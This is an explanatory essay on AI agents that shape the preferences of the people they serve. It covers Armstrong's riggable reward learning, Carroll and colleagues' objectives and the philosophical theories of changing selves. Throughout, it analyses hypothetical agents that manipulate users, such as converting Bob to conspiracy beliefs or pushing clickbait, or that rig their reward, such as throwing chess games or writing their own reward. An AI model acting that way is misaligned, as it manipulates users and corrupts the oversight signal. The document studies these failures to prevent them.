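So far the designer has known every reward function. A real assistant has to learn what a person wants while acting, so it may be able to steer what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it expects to learn. The child in their career example rigs the process by choosing to ask the mother instead of the father.

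They also define a stricter standard. A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment alone determine the reward function, so that the agent's actions can only give it evidence about those facts. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h)

for every reward function R and every complete history h of actions and observations.

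A process can be impossible to rig and still be influenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say banker or doctor, independently of the other. The child has a 50% chance of each answer whichever parent they ask, so their choice of parent can't make banking more likely. But if the parents disagree, that choice determines the child's career.

Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as white or black depending on a coin toss, and will learn from the toss that it should win with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, so that it earns its reward if the other side wins. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning, but it hasn't rigged anything, since each goal is still equally likely.

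Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same best policy. They also prove that under an unriggable process, no other policy is certain to do better than the best policy according to every reward function. Under a riggable process, another policy can be certain to do better, as in the example of the child who gives up a point to ask the mother.

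Their remedy is to have the agent maximize the reward function it would have learned under a fixed default policy. In their example, an agent told to maximize the reward function that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write one itself. It gains nothing by doing so if we instead tell it to maximize the reward function that someone would have written had we never switched it on.

They tested this on a small grid, where money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. An ordinary learning agent avoids asking, because until it asks, it treats both careers as equally likely. It takes the money, and its expected reward is 4.9, although its score under the doctor's reward function is −0.1. An agent that uses the answer the mother would have given goes directly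 to the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

For Alice, the remedy would mean working out what she would have asked for next year if nobody had switched the assistant on. Soothing her wouldn't change the answer, but neither would anything she learned with the assistant's help or any later attempt to correct the assistant. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so developers would have to decide a great deal in advance. This is a serious drawback, because the reason for concern is that people change their minds.

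### Endorsement by the final self, with a cap on change

Kanwal and Tran's proposal, Constructive Alignment, starts from the view that AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever designers do, so the aim should be to keep the influence acceptable. The system maximizes an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole interaction, subject to several constraints. One requires the person's final self to endorse what happened:

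D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the final preference state, and D measures how much the final self would have preferred a readily available alternative. Another constraint caps how far the person may diverge from a baseline policy π₀:

Σ_t d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]) ≤ B, with each term at most δ.

The function d measures the distance between the average preference states under the two policies. B is a budget for the whole interaction, and δ limits the change at any one step.

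The two constraints partly make up for each other's faults. Converted Bob endorses his conversion, so endorsement alone wouldn't protect him. If natural Bob is at 0 and influenced Bob is at 1, a cap of δ = 0.1 forbids any plan that is certain to convert him. Keeping him influenced when he would have recovered also counts toward the cap, so the cap limits lock-in. It still lets a recommender introduce someone to a new band, which constrained real-time reward forbids. Endorsement, in turn, rules out small changes that the cap allows but the person would regret.

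The formula still has several faults. Because it compares averages, the agent could convert Bob with a probability of 10% and stay within the limit of 0.1. Across a million users like Bob, that would produce about a hundred thousand believers, all of whom endorse what happened to them. If people's political views are scored from −1 to 1 and the baseline average is 0, a system could push half of them to each extreme without changing the average. Comparing the full probability distributions, as constrained real-time reward does, would fix this fault.

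The budget also penalizes lasting changes, however good they are. If a tutor permanently shifts a student's preferences by 0.1, they diverge from the baseline by 0.1 at every step, and a budget of 10 runs out after a hundred steps. A larger budget would help the tutor but would again allow plans that exploit the final-reward objective, such as letting Derek's ambition return just in time for him to endorse the whole plan.

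The two constraints also cannot distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because the numbers are identical. Any cap loose enough to let Diana's trainer nudge her would also let the agent convert Bob. Another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints handles these cases better. It forbids the system to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences, which would rule out most conspiracy content but not a suggestion to exercise. It works because it uses information that the reward functions leave out. Kanwal and Tran restrict it to questions of fact and advise caution where reliable evidence is scarce. They present the framework as a sketch and leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline for others to choose.

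### What would have happened without the agent

All these proposals depend on a baseline or default, and which one is chosen can decide the outcome. An example is the user who scores clickbait 10 and news 8 while trusting, and clickbait 1 and news 4 once disillusioned. Without the agent, the user might have used a feed that showed only news or one that showed only clickbait. The table gives the best plan over ten steps for each of these baselines, with the total of the scores the user gives at each step.

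| Objective | If the baseline is a news feed | If the baseline is a clickbait feed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-shifts | Clickbait throughout (19) | Clickbait once, then news (46) |
| Constrained real-time reward | News throughout (80) | Clickbait once, then news (46) |
| ParetoUD | News throughout (80) | Clickbait throughout (19) |

If the baseline is a clickbait feed, constrained real-time reward requires the agent to disillusion the user, because the baseline feed would have done so anyway. ParetoUD reproduces whichever feed the designer chose as the baseline. Carroll and colleagues treat news as the default in their version of this example and call that choice somewhat arbitrary.

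Finding a baseline is even harder when someone has used the system for years. "Without the assistant" could mean that Alice never had it, or that it stops working today. If it stops today, she may struggle for a while because she has got out of the habit of planning her own meals, and the baseline will include that struggle. It will also treat any effect the assistant has already had on her preferences as natural, just as restarting the baseline at every step does for influenced Bob.

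If she never had it, the baseline describes a life that nobody has observed. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't identify the effects their method needs beyond a single step, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions. Experiments can measure what happens when people stop using a product. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomized study in which deactivating Facebook before the 2018 US election reduced political polarization and increased well-being. But the participants had already used Facebook and still lived among people who used it, so the result doesn't establish what they would have wanted if Facebook had never existed.

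A person's natural course may not be worth preserving, even if designers can estimate it well. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when that course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. They suggest choosing the baseline to fit the setting, for example by comparing an educational system with a human tutor. That comparison is sensible, but it reflects how much influence the designer thinks a good teacher should have, rather than what would have happened to the student otherwise. With a neutral baseline, the designer would not have had to make that kind of judgement.

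## Whether any choice of moment avoids both manipulation and staleness

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives on five examples and judge each result. The table shows the best policy under each objective when Bob starts out natural, Derek ambitious, the news reader trusting, Diana tired, and the man with the water aiming for two units. Every objective except the myopic one looks at least three steps ahead, and the default feed shows news. A ✓ marks behaviour they consider desirable, (✓) more or less acceptable, ✗ undesirable and ? hard to assess. They stress that these are value judgements and that readers may disagree.

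| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana | Man with the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial-reward | Leave alone ✓ | Push into poetry ✗ | Clickbait ✗ | Leave alone (✓) | Raise target to 3 ? |
| Myopic | Leave alone ✓ | Push into poetry ✗ | Clickbait, then news ✗ | Leave alone (✓) | Raise target to 4 ✗ |
| Real-time-reward | Convert ✗ | Leave alone ✓ | News, clickbait at the end ✓ | Nudge ? | Leave alone (✓) |
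| Final-reward | Convert ✗ | Push until the last step ✗ | News ✓ | Nudge ? | Leave alone (✓) |
| Privileged (changed self) | Convert ✗ | Leave alone ✓ | News ✓ | Nudge ? | Raise target to 4 ? |
| Natural-shifts | Leave alone ✓ | Push into poetry ✗ | Clickbait ✗ | Leave alone (✓) | Raise target to 3 ? |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone ✓ | Leave alone ✓ | News ✓ | Leave alone (✓) | Leave alone (✓) |
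| ParetoUD | Leave alone ✓ | Leave alone ✓ | News ✓ | Leave alone (✓) | Raise target to 3 ? |

The table shows a privileged reward function taken from the changed self, because one taken from the starting self gives the same results as the first row. Where several policies tie for best, Carroll and colleagues list the least desirable. This explains the myopic system's odd choice for the man with the water, since no action scores better than another when the system looks only one step ahead.

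Only the last two rows have no ✗. Constrained real-time reward picks the default action in all five examples and ParetoUD picks it in four, so they avoid harm largely by doing nothing. Replanning at every step doesn't change this.

The table can't show the harm of inaction, because Carroll and colleagues don't mark helping someone to change as clearly good in any of the five examples. This omission makes constrained real-time reward look better than it does in Taylor's case, where it leaves Taylor stuck between cooking and teaching. All three of Taylor's possible selves think that is the worst outcome. The initial-reward and real-time-reward objectives both recommend a career.

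ParetoUD also recommends a career to Taylor, but it could fail Charlie, the man with the therapy chatbot. If he now gives a low score to any attempt to question his unhealthy patterns of thought, he vetoes the therapy, no matter how grateful he would be for it after recovering.

### The dilemma as an argument

These results suggest a general argument, although Carroll and colleagues don't set it out in this form:

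1. Either the agent's score depends on preferences that the agent can affect, or it doesn't.
2. If it does, then in some situation the agent scores best by changing those preferences in an objectionable way.
3. If it doesn't, then in some situation the agent ignores a change that it should respect.
4. So every objective goes wrong in some situation.

The situation that the second premise requires is easy to construct for any objective that gives different scores to two courses of events that differ only in the person's preferences. In that situation, the agent can bring about either course at no cost, and the lower-scoring one would happen by default, so the agent scores higher by changing the person. If the objective ignores how the change came about, it will reward the use of conspiracy content as readily as the use of an honest explanation.

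The recipe doesn't work on an objective that forbids departures from the no-action baseline, or penalizes them heavily enough, because the default course then never scores lower. Constrained real-time reward is such an objective. It lets Erin's assistant switch to mild food when her taste changes, and it creates no incentive to influence her. So in a narrow sense one of the eight objectives avoids both manipulation and staleness, at least where the baseline is harmless, but it also rules out all influence, including helpful influence.

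The third premise assumes that some changes the agent helped to cause deserve respect. Suppose Alice's assistant correctly explains that her doctor misread a test, and she decides that a weekly burger is fine. An objective that ignores every preference the assistant influenced will keep scoring the burger by her old preferences. The natural-shifts objective has this fault, even though it accounts for changes that would have happened anyway. Anyone who accepts this result because they think changes an AI system helped to cause never deserve respect would also have to say that an AI tutor that has taught a student to love algebra should keep treating the student as bored by it.

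Re-planning fits neither of the two options in the first premise. It scores today's plan by preferences that the agent may have changed yesterday, but today's plan can't gain by changing them again. The case against re-planning therefore rests on failures specific to it, such as buying Erin ten spicy dinners before her taste changes.

### Asking all the selves at once

ParetoUD requires every possible self to agree, so the agent can't choose its own judge. But each self scores every step of the plan, regardless of which self will live through that step. Suppose Erin would get no dinner by default, which both her selves score 0. The assistant could serve four mild dinners while she still loves spicy food, then six spicy ones after she has come to prefer mild food. Spicy-loving Erin scores the plan 60 − 20 = 40, and mild-loving Erin scores it 40 − 30 = 10. Both prefer it to no dinner, and no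 other plan is better for one self without being worse for the other. ParetoUD therefore accepts a plan under which Erin dislikes every meal when she eats it.

A better tie-breaking rule would fix this. Serving each dinner when she wants it also passes the test, with scores of 10 and 40, and has the highest total real-time reward.

Carroll and colleagues also consider treating the selves like members of a society and combining their scores by a standard rule. Their preliminary work suggested that this wouldn't necessarily do better, and Bob's example supports that finding. If the agent shows him conspiracy content at k of ten steps, natural Bob's total is 100 − 110k and influenced Bob's is 200k − 1,000. Three common rules give the following results.

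| Rule | Steps with conspiracy content |
|---|---|
| Make the sum of the two totals as high as possible | 10 |
| Make the lower of the two totals as high as possible | 4 |
| Make the largest regret as small as possible | 7 |

A self's regret is the gap between its total and the best total it could have had. At seven steps, natural Bob's regret is 770 and influenced Bob's is 600. Any other whole number of steps gives one of them a regret above 770. Carroll and colleagues expect the regret rule to cause problems because it compares regrets across selves, and someone could always choose numbers that make the comparison favor manipulation.

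Mixing feedback from many people at many moments doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues argue that this amounts to privileging a reward function that perhaps no real person holds. They think such a mixture is unlikely to strike the right balance between the selves by accident.

### Why Bob and Diana get the same treatment

Every objective in the table treats Bob and Diana alike, because their cases have identical reward numbers and transitions. An objective that converts Bob also nudges Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has one right answer, a general objective may be unable to find it from the mathematical structure. If we should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, for example, any rule based only on that structure will be wrong about at least one of them, since it must give the same answer for both.

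This argument doesn't apply to a rule that uses the labels on the actions, such as "encourage exercise but not conspiracy theories". Carroll and colleagues accept that designers can write such rules for simple cases, but doubt that anyone could do so for a social media feed, which influences people's hobbies, travel plans and party loyalties at once.

The argument also depends on nudging Diana being right, which they assume only for the sake of argument. They themselves judge it acceptable to leave both people alone. The argument is stronger if the same numbers describe a patient who resists physiotherapy and is glad of it once it begins to work.

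An objector may say that the model omits the relevant facts. We distrust influenced Bob because of how he formed his views, and a model that recorded this would distinguish him from Diana. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could elicit all such facts, and they reply that a learning method could plausibly produce the same numbers in both cases. Even if the method recovered each self's true reward function, different people's scores might not be on a common scale, so the numbers could still match.

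The objector is right about the logic. The argument shows only that reward numbers and transitions contain too little information, so a fuller description might still be enough. The reply about practical difficulty is more convincing for a feed with millions of items than for an assistant that only plans meals. But if the extra facts do settle the matter, it is because we can learn from them which ways of changing a person are acceptable, and we could not learn that from any choice of moment.

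### Preferences about one's own preferences

One missing fact is what people want to want. Tired Diana may dislike the nudge but wish she were the sort of person who welcomed it. Philosophers and economists call this a second-order preference or meta-preference. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the reward functions in a DR-MDP so that they can score changes in the person directly. The reward function would then have the form

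R_φ(s, θ, a, s′, θ′),

where φ is the self who gives the score, and θ and θ′ are the person's preference states before and after the step.

Suppose tired Diana adds 150 points to any step that leaves her energized. She now scores a nudge at −100 + 150 = 50, compared with 10 for being left alone. If natural Bob adds no such bonus for becoming a believer, an agent using the initial-reward objective nudges Diana and leaves Bob alone. The two cases now differ in structure, so the objective gives different results without relying on labels.

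However, an agent may be able to change second-order preferences too. Carroll and colleagues report that the economist David George argued in 2001 that most preference changes are first-order. Even when second-order preferences change, he thought, we can still judge whether someone is better off, as long as they don't change in step with first-order ones. Bob's conversion may not meet this condition. If influenced Bob is glad to be a believer and wants to remain one, his second-order preference has changed along with his first-order one, and his initial and influenced selves disagree about which preferences he should have.

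Kanwal and Tran propose a richer description of this kind. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. One of their constraints limits the total conflict between layers over time:

Σ_t γ^t · D(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε.

Here D measures how far the layers disagree about what to do, γ gives less weight to later conflict, and ε is the amount of conflict allowed. The layers could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's if she has a long-standing commitment to fitness and he has no such commitment to conspiracy theories.

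The constraint doesn't specify which layer should change, though. Alice's assistant could help her resist fast food, or it could soothe her until she no longer cares about her health. Either would end the conflict, and soothing her may end it sooner. Kanwal and Tran's limits on influence and factual error might rule this out, but the conflict measure would not.

Kanwal and Tran call their constraints "meta-preferences", but designers set them, so they may not reflect what a particular person wants to want. One constraint requires the system to preserve people's ability to shape their own future when the system is unsure what they want. This doesn't clearly distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, since in both the original state returns if the agent does nothing. Kanwal and Tran accept that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements.

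### Telling a bias from a preference

A designer who wants to add the missing facts must first learn them, and behaviour may not reveal them. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2019 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, as showing that learning people's biases is impossible in general.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a more specific result about a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and the user recognizes every success but mistakes 40% of failures for successes. The user then sees it succeed 70% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). An unbiased user whose option really succeeds 70% of the time would make the same choices with the same probabilities, if both users start with the same beliefs and choose by the same method. An observer who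 sees only their choices therefore can't tell them apart better than chance, however long the record. In simulations, classifiers that tried to distinguish the two users were right 50% of the time.

An observer can do better by intervening if the user has confirmation bias. In this model, the surer such a user is that an option is good, the more likely they are to mistake its failures for successes. If the observer makes the favored option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives it up, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In the simulations, the choices of the two kinds of user barely overlapped after 16 rounds when the observer forced them to keep trying the option, and after 27 rounds when the users chose freely. The test reveals nothing about a user who recognizes every failure but misses some successes.

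Biechy and colleagues didn't test the method on people, and their guarantees don't cover users whose goals change. They admit sixteen failures in a row would frustrate real users or drive them away, and say nobody should fabricate outcomes. They also note that detecting a bias neither corrects it nor makes the user better off.

Their proof supports the doubt that logs of behaviour can supply the missing facts, and their test offers a limited way around this problem. But the test also influences users, since it lowers an unbiased user's opinion of the option. It also doesn't affect the argument about Bob and Diana, which assumes that the designer already knows every reward function.

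### Counterexamples and impossibility theorems

Carroll and colleagues show that each of eight objectives fails in some example, either by causing undesirable influence or by being too cautious. They also show that a rule that uses only the model's structure must treat Bob and Diana alike. They haven't proved that every possible objective fails, and their framework allows infinitely many ways of scoring a whole course of events. They say only that a straightforward solution may not exist, and that designers will have to choose between two risks. An agent that acts only where the benefit is unambiguous may do very little, while designers who decide which kinds of influence are acceptable may decide wrongly.

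In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a stronger kind of result. He proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can handle every possible set of rankings and also meet three conditions. If everyone ranks one option above another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two. No single voter may always get their way. Anyone designing such a method must therefore give up at least one of these four requirements.

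Carroll and colleagues offer no comparable list of conditions for changing preferences. The closest they come is a conflict among three requirements: using only the model's structure, leaving Bob alone and nudging Diana. But the last two are judgments about particular cases, which a reader can reject more easily than a general principle.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that voters only rank the options. One way to avoid his result is to let voters say how strongly they prefer each option, on a shared scale. The real-time-reward objective already compares the preferences of a person's selves at different times on such a scale, but it still converts Bob.

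Finally, unlike in Arrow's setting, where the voters don't change, an AI agent can change the selves whose preferences it combines. Carroll and colleagues find a similar problem in a 2013 model by David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia, in which a group makes a series of decisions while its members' preferences change. On their reading, the model's best policy may begin with actions that everyone dislikes, if those actions lead the members to agree later.

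## Philosophical theories of which self's preferences count

Economists and philosophers asked which moment's preferences should guide a plan long before anyone asked this about AI agents. Their theories concern people planning their own lives, so they don't translate directly into objectives for an agent that plans for someone else. But the theories offer reasons to trust one self over another, which the reward numbers for Bob and Diana don't include.

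### Plans that a later self will not carry out

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a person who divides a fixed stock of goods over time. The enjoyment the person gets from consuming at each date never changes. But the person also weights each date by its distance from the present, and this distance shrinks as time passes.

Suppose a person gives a weight of 1 to today, 0.5 to tomorrow and 0.4 to the day after. On Monday the person can plan a treat worth 6 on Tuesday or one worth 10 on Wednesday. These are worth 3 and 4 on Monday, so the person plans to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 6 and 5, so the person takes the smaller treat, without having learned anything or acquired a new taste. Strotz proved that weights rule out such reversals in general only if the weight for a date d days away is k^d, for some constant k. With k = 0.8, the treats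 are worth 4.8 and 6.4 on Monday and 6 and 8 on Tuesday, so the person keeps to the plan.

Someone who doesn't notice the problem keeps making plans and abandoning them, as a re-planning agent does. A person who sees it can "precommit" by taking away the later self's options, or can choose the best plan among those the later selves will carry out. Strotz called the second approach "consistent planning", and it is the one a sophisticated agent takes.

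Strotz thought it equally rational for today's self to bind tomorrow's self and for tomorrow's self to want to break free. He concluded that we can't settle the matter by letting the consumer decide, because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". His practical advice was that a person is a good judge of how to divide spending between two dates if both are at least a couple of years away, but a worse one when an immediate pleasure does harm later.

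By this standard, Alice's request about next month's meals deserves more trust than an order she places while hungry. This is a reason to use her initial reward function, but only when temptation is what changes her preferences. Strotz's model doesn't cover cases where Alice has changed her mind, after reflection, about what a good life includes.

### Parfit on past and future desires

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares two theories of what a person has most reason to do. According to the Present-aim Theory, a person has most reason to do whatever best fulfils their present desires. According to the Self-interest Theory, they have most reason to do whatever makes their whole life go best, and the timing of a benefit or desire makes no difference in itself, a requirement Parfit calls temporal neutrality.

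The Present-aim Theory has several versions. The instrumental version takes Alice's desire for a burger as it is. The deliberative version uses what she would want now if she knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. The critical version adds that some desires give no reason to act even if they survive such reflection. All of them depend on Alice as she is at the time of acting, so the closest objective is re-planning. The deliberative version might discount influenced Bob's wish for conspiracy content if he would lose that wish on learning the facts.

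Parfit tests temporal neutrality with desires that people have lost. Some desires no longer matter once they are lost. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably want this only if I still feel like swimming then. But suppose that for fifty years a man's strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours. He wants both even if he later stops caring, and he pays regularly into a fund for the city. Then he finds a new passion and loses interest in Venice. If all his desires count equally, and strong ones count for more the longer they last, his desires from those fifty years may outweigh those from the few years he has left. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying, although he will never want to pay again.

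A defender of the Self-interest Theory could say he may ignore his old desires because he has changed his mind about what is worth wanting. Parfit replies that the same reasoning would have to apply to future desires. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and risk but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. Temporal neutrality requires the young man to give those later values equal weight even if he finds them contemptible. He might have to avoid signing a petition because it could embarrass his middle-aged self. Parfit thinks this is clearly irrational. If the young man believed his later values would be better justified, he would in effect hold them already.

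In the poet example, which Carroll and colleagues adapted for Derek, the defender can't appeal to a change of mind. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he would later prefer something else. He lost the desire without deciding that poetry mattered any less. The defender must either say that Parfit still has a strong reason to write poems, which most people find hard to believe, or concede that lost desires don't count. But if a desire can stop counting because it is past, the defender has to explain why a desire that doesn't exist yet should count now.

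Derek says he would have hated being a poet, but Parfit doesn't say this about himself. Parfit looks back after losing the ambition, so his example counts against an assistant that keeps Derek writing for the sake of a desire Derek has lost. It doesn't settle whether the assistant should have encouraged Derek while he still had that desire.

The Present-aim Theory also gives a different answer at each age. The young man may ignore the values he will hold in middle age, and twenty years later he may ignore the values he held when young. An assistant that serves him throughout could follow whatever values he holds at the time, but it would then help the young man do things whose consequences the older man has to live with.

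### Pettigrew's weighted selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group whose members are past, present and future selves. The present self decides on the group's behalf by choosing the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) Σ_i α_{s,i} · U_{s,i}(a).

Here s is a way the world and the person's values could turn out, and P(s | a) is the probability the present self gives to s, supposing the person does a. U_{s,i}(a) is the utility the self at time i gives to doing a in s. The weights α_{s,i} add up to 1 within each s.

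Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and she rates police work 3 and conservation 5, as she did in the past. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will rate police work 10. If she takes the conservation job, her values won't change. Conservation is therefore worth 5 however the preferences of her past, present and future selves are weighted, while the value of police work depends on the weighting.

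| Weight on past, present and future Aneri | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 5.8 | 5 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 4.4 | 5 |

If her past self has no weight, she should join the police when her present self's weight is below 5/7, or about 0.71. The last row gives half the weight to her past self and divides the rest in the same proportions as the row above, which reverses the choice.

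The same arithmetic applies to Bob. Natural Bob scores ten steps of conspiracy content at −1,000, and converted Bob scores them at 1,000. Doing nothing scores 100, so the agent should leave Bob alone only if natural Bob's weight is at least 0.45. If the self at each step counts equally, natural Bob's weight is 0.1, because he exists for only the first of the ten steps. The agent then converts him, for a weighted score of 800, the same as the real-time-reward total.

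#### Setting the weights

Pettigrew rejects nearly all the rational constraints on the weights that he considers, and thinks the few he accepts are closer to moral requirements. For example, he doesn't think reason requires equal weights, because they could leave people alienated from their own decisions. Instead, he offers considerations to reflect on, based on Parfit's idea that we should care more about selves to whom we are closely connected. Selves can be connected by shared memories and beliefs, by shared values, or by sacrifices one has made that benefit the other.

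These connections might distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. The tired and energized Dianas probably share most of their memories and commitments, while the natural and influenced Bobs may disagree about much of the world.

Past selves may have a claim on present choices because of the sacrifices they made, though Parfit's examples make such a claim look doubtful. Pettigrew describes Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and wanted her to go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let that wish tip the balance. He compares her with Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but now wants to study physics. Her earlier selves gave up time with friends to practise music and to study at school, and the studying helped her get a place to study physics. Pettigrew concludes that she may give their wishes some weight. This shows only that she is permitted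 to do so, so a designer still doesn't know how much weight to give Erin's love of spicy food after she has lost it.

#### Comparing the selves' scores

A weighted sum requires all the selves to use the same scale. Economists usually measure one person's utilities by offering gambles between the best and worst outcomes, but this leaves the zero point and the unit arbitrary. Moving one self's zero point can reverse the choice, as it did for the plan that both of a person's selves rejected. If we subtract 6 from every score Aneri gives as a police officer, conservation wins whatever the weights are.

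Pettigrew rejects the rule that gives every self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, because a man would then raise the value of his lemon ice cream by imagining ever more horrible tortures. Pettigrew also rejects using outcomes that Aneri values equally before and after her values change to compare her selves' values, because a full description of any outcome includes her career, which she now values differently.

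His own method compares differences. Suppose Aneri judges that

U_0(o_1) − U_0(o_2) = U_0(o_2) − U_1(o_2),

where U_0 is her old utility function, U_1 is her new one, and o_1 and o_2 are outcomes. If her old values for o_1 and o_2 were 1 and 3, her new value for o_2 must be 5. A second judgement of this kind, about another pair of outcomes, fixes both the unit and the zero point. Pettigrew thinks people can reasonably make such comparisons. But a person is best placed to make them after the change, and by then an agent may have affected how influenced Bob remembers his old views.

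#### How finely to describe the outcomes

Another objection is that the answer can depend on how much detail the outcomes include. Pettigrew illustrates this with two friends, Maura and Noni, who can see a film or stay at home, which both value at 0. Maura gives the film 3 if it is a biography and −5 if it is a political drama, while Noni's scores are the other way round. Each is 75% confident that the film is the kind they like, so each expects a value of 1 and wants to go. But if we average their scores for each kind of film first, both kinds are worth −1 and the pair should stay at home.

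The same thing can happen with one person's selves. Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or future self cares about. This settles the answer in principle, but a designer can't easily check that a model of Alice's life contains everything she will ever care about.

### Experiences that change the person who judges them

To use Pettigrew's formula, Aneri needs some idea of what she will value later. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that in some important decisions people can't find this out in advance. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes the definitions from Paul's book. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they could not have learned without it. It is personally transformative if it substantially revises their core preferences or how they experience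 being themselves.

In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends and relatives have already done it, and they tell you it is amazing. But they have all acquired a vampire's preferences, so their reports may not show how good it would be for you.

Pettigrew replies by including the uncertainty in the calculation. If Aneri thinks her police-officer self is equally likely to score the job 10 or 2, she uses the average, 6. With equal weights on her present and future selves, police work falls from 6.5 to 4.5, and conservation scores higher. This works if she can assign reasonable probabilities. An AI agent with records of many people's careers might assign them better than she can, but the records wouldn't determine how much weight her future self deserves.

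Paul's own answer gives weight to discovery. In a passage from her book, quoted in Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, she argues that even choices that lead to hardship bring revelation, because people find out what it is like to live with the resulting preferences. This can be a good reason for Alice to choose a new life, but it is a weaker reason for her assistant to change her without asking, since she would then be discovering the results of someone else's choice.

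### "As judged by themselves"

Public policy has a version of the final-reward objective. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend "nudges", such as listing healthy food first on a menu, which steer people's choices without removing any options. They consider a nudge acceptable if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) interprets the judge as the person after the nudge, imagined with all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought.

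As with other idealized selves, someone has to choose the ideal conditions, here by deciding which habits are irrational. Suppose a government nudges a worker to raise their pension contribution from £140 to £200 a month. Whether the idealized worker approves may depend on whether we correct their heavy discounting of the future as a mistake or leave it in place.

Paul and Sunstein found a more serious problem in cases where the nudge changes the person's values. Pettigrew illustrates it with someone who prefers to remain childless. The government nudges them into adopting, they come to love the child, and they are sincerely glad. The nudge passes the test because it gave them an end they didn't have before. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test is indeterminate for such experiences because, like Harman's fourteen-year-old, people might be happy whichever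 way they chose. They suggest that welfare criteria might settle these cases, despite serious doubts about whether the different lives can be compared.

A natural fix is to ask the person both before and after the nudge, the test that ParetoUD generalizes. In the 2022 paper, Pettigrew argues that this test fails too, and he uses his weighted sum to look for a better one.

In one of his earlier examples, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Neither choice would satisfy her both before and after she made it. ParetoUD would leave the novel unwritten, but only because not writing it is the default.

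Krister Bykvist's 2006 paper *Prudence for Changing Selves* discusses a similar case, in which someone will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they don't. Bykvist argued that what you prudentially ought to do depends on how you would regard each life while leading it, not on how you would regard it if you never led it. Suppose Cheragh would rate her life 4 if she wrote the novel and 5 if she didn't. On his view, she should not write it, even if the Cheragh who didn't write it would rate the writer's life 8.

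This can give an answer when asking before and after does not, provided the two scores are on the same scale. It also supports scoring plans by the preferences of the people who live with the results, as the real-time-reward and final-reward objectives do. In Bob's case, though, it compares influenced Bob's score of 1,000 with natural Bob's 100, so it favors converting him.

### Which changes are legitimate

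Some philosophers consider how a preference arose. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it has adjusted to the available options through a process the person neither chose nor noticed. He distinguishes this from deliberately training yourself to want what you can have.

Elster's idea applies well to the kitchen robot that blocks the plates until the human player gives up and comes to prefer carrying onions. The player's satisfaction is poor evidence that the robot served them well, because the robot removed the alternative. Elster's idea applies less well to Bob, who had other things to look at the whole time.

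Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes a more promising way of changing. Someone who takes a music class to learn to love classical music knows they don't yet fully appreciate its value, but is working towards doing so. The later self's judgement therefore already has some authority with the present self. If tired Diana is trying to become someone who enjoys exercise, her trainer has a reason to nudge her. The trainer has no such reason if Diana lacks that aspiration, and Callard's account leaves open what to do if the trainer gave it to her.

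Nora Ammann applies these questions to AI in *The Value Change Problem* (2023), a series of essays. She argues that the legitimacy of a value change depends on the process behind it, especially on whether people can still direct how their own values develop. On her account, AI systems could do harm by causing illegitimate changes (manipulation) or by preventing legitimate ones (lock-in). A designer would still need a way to detect whether Alice is directing a change or merely going along with it. Pettigrew observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) that theorists have hardly considered what preference change means for autonomy.

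| Theory | Closest scoring rule | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
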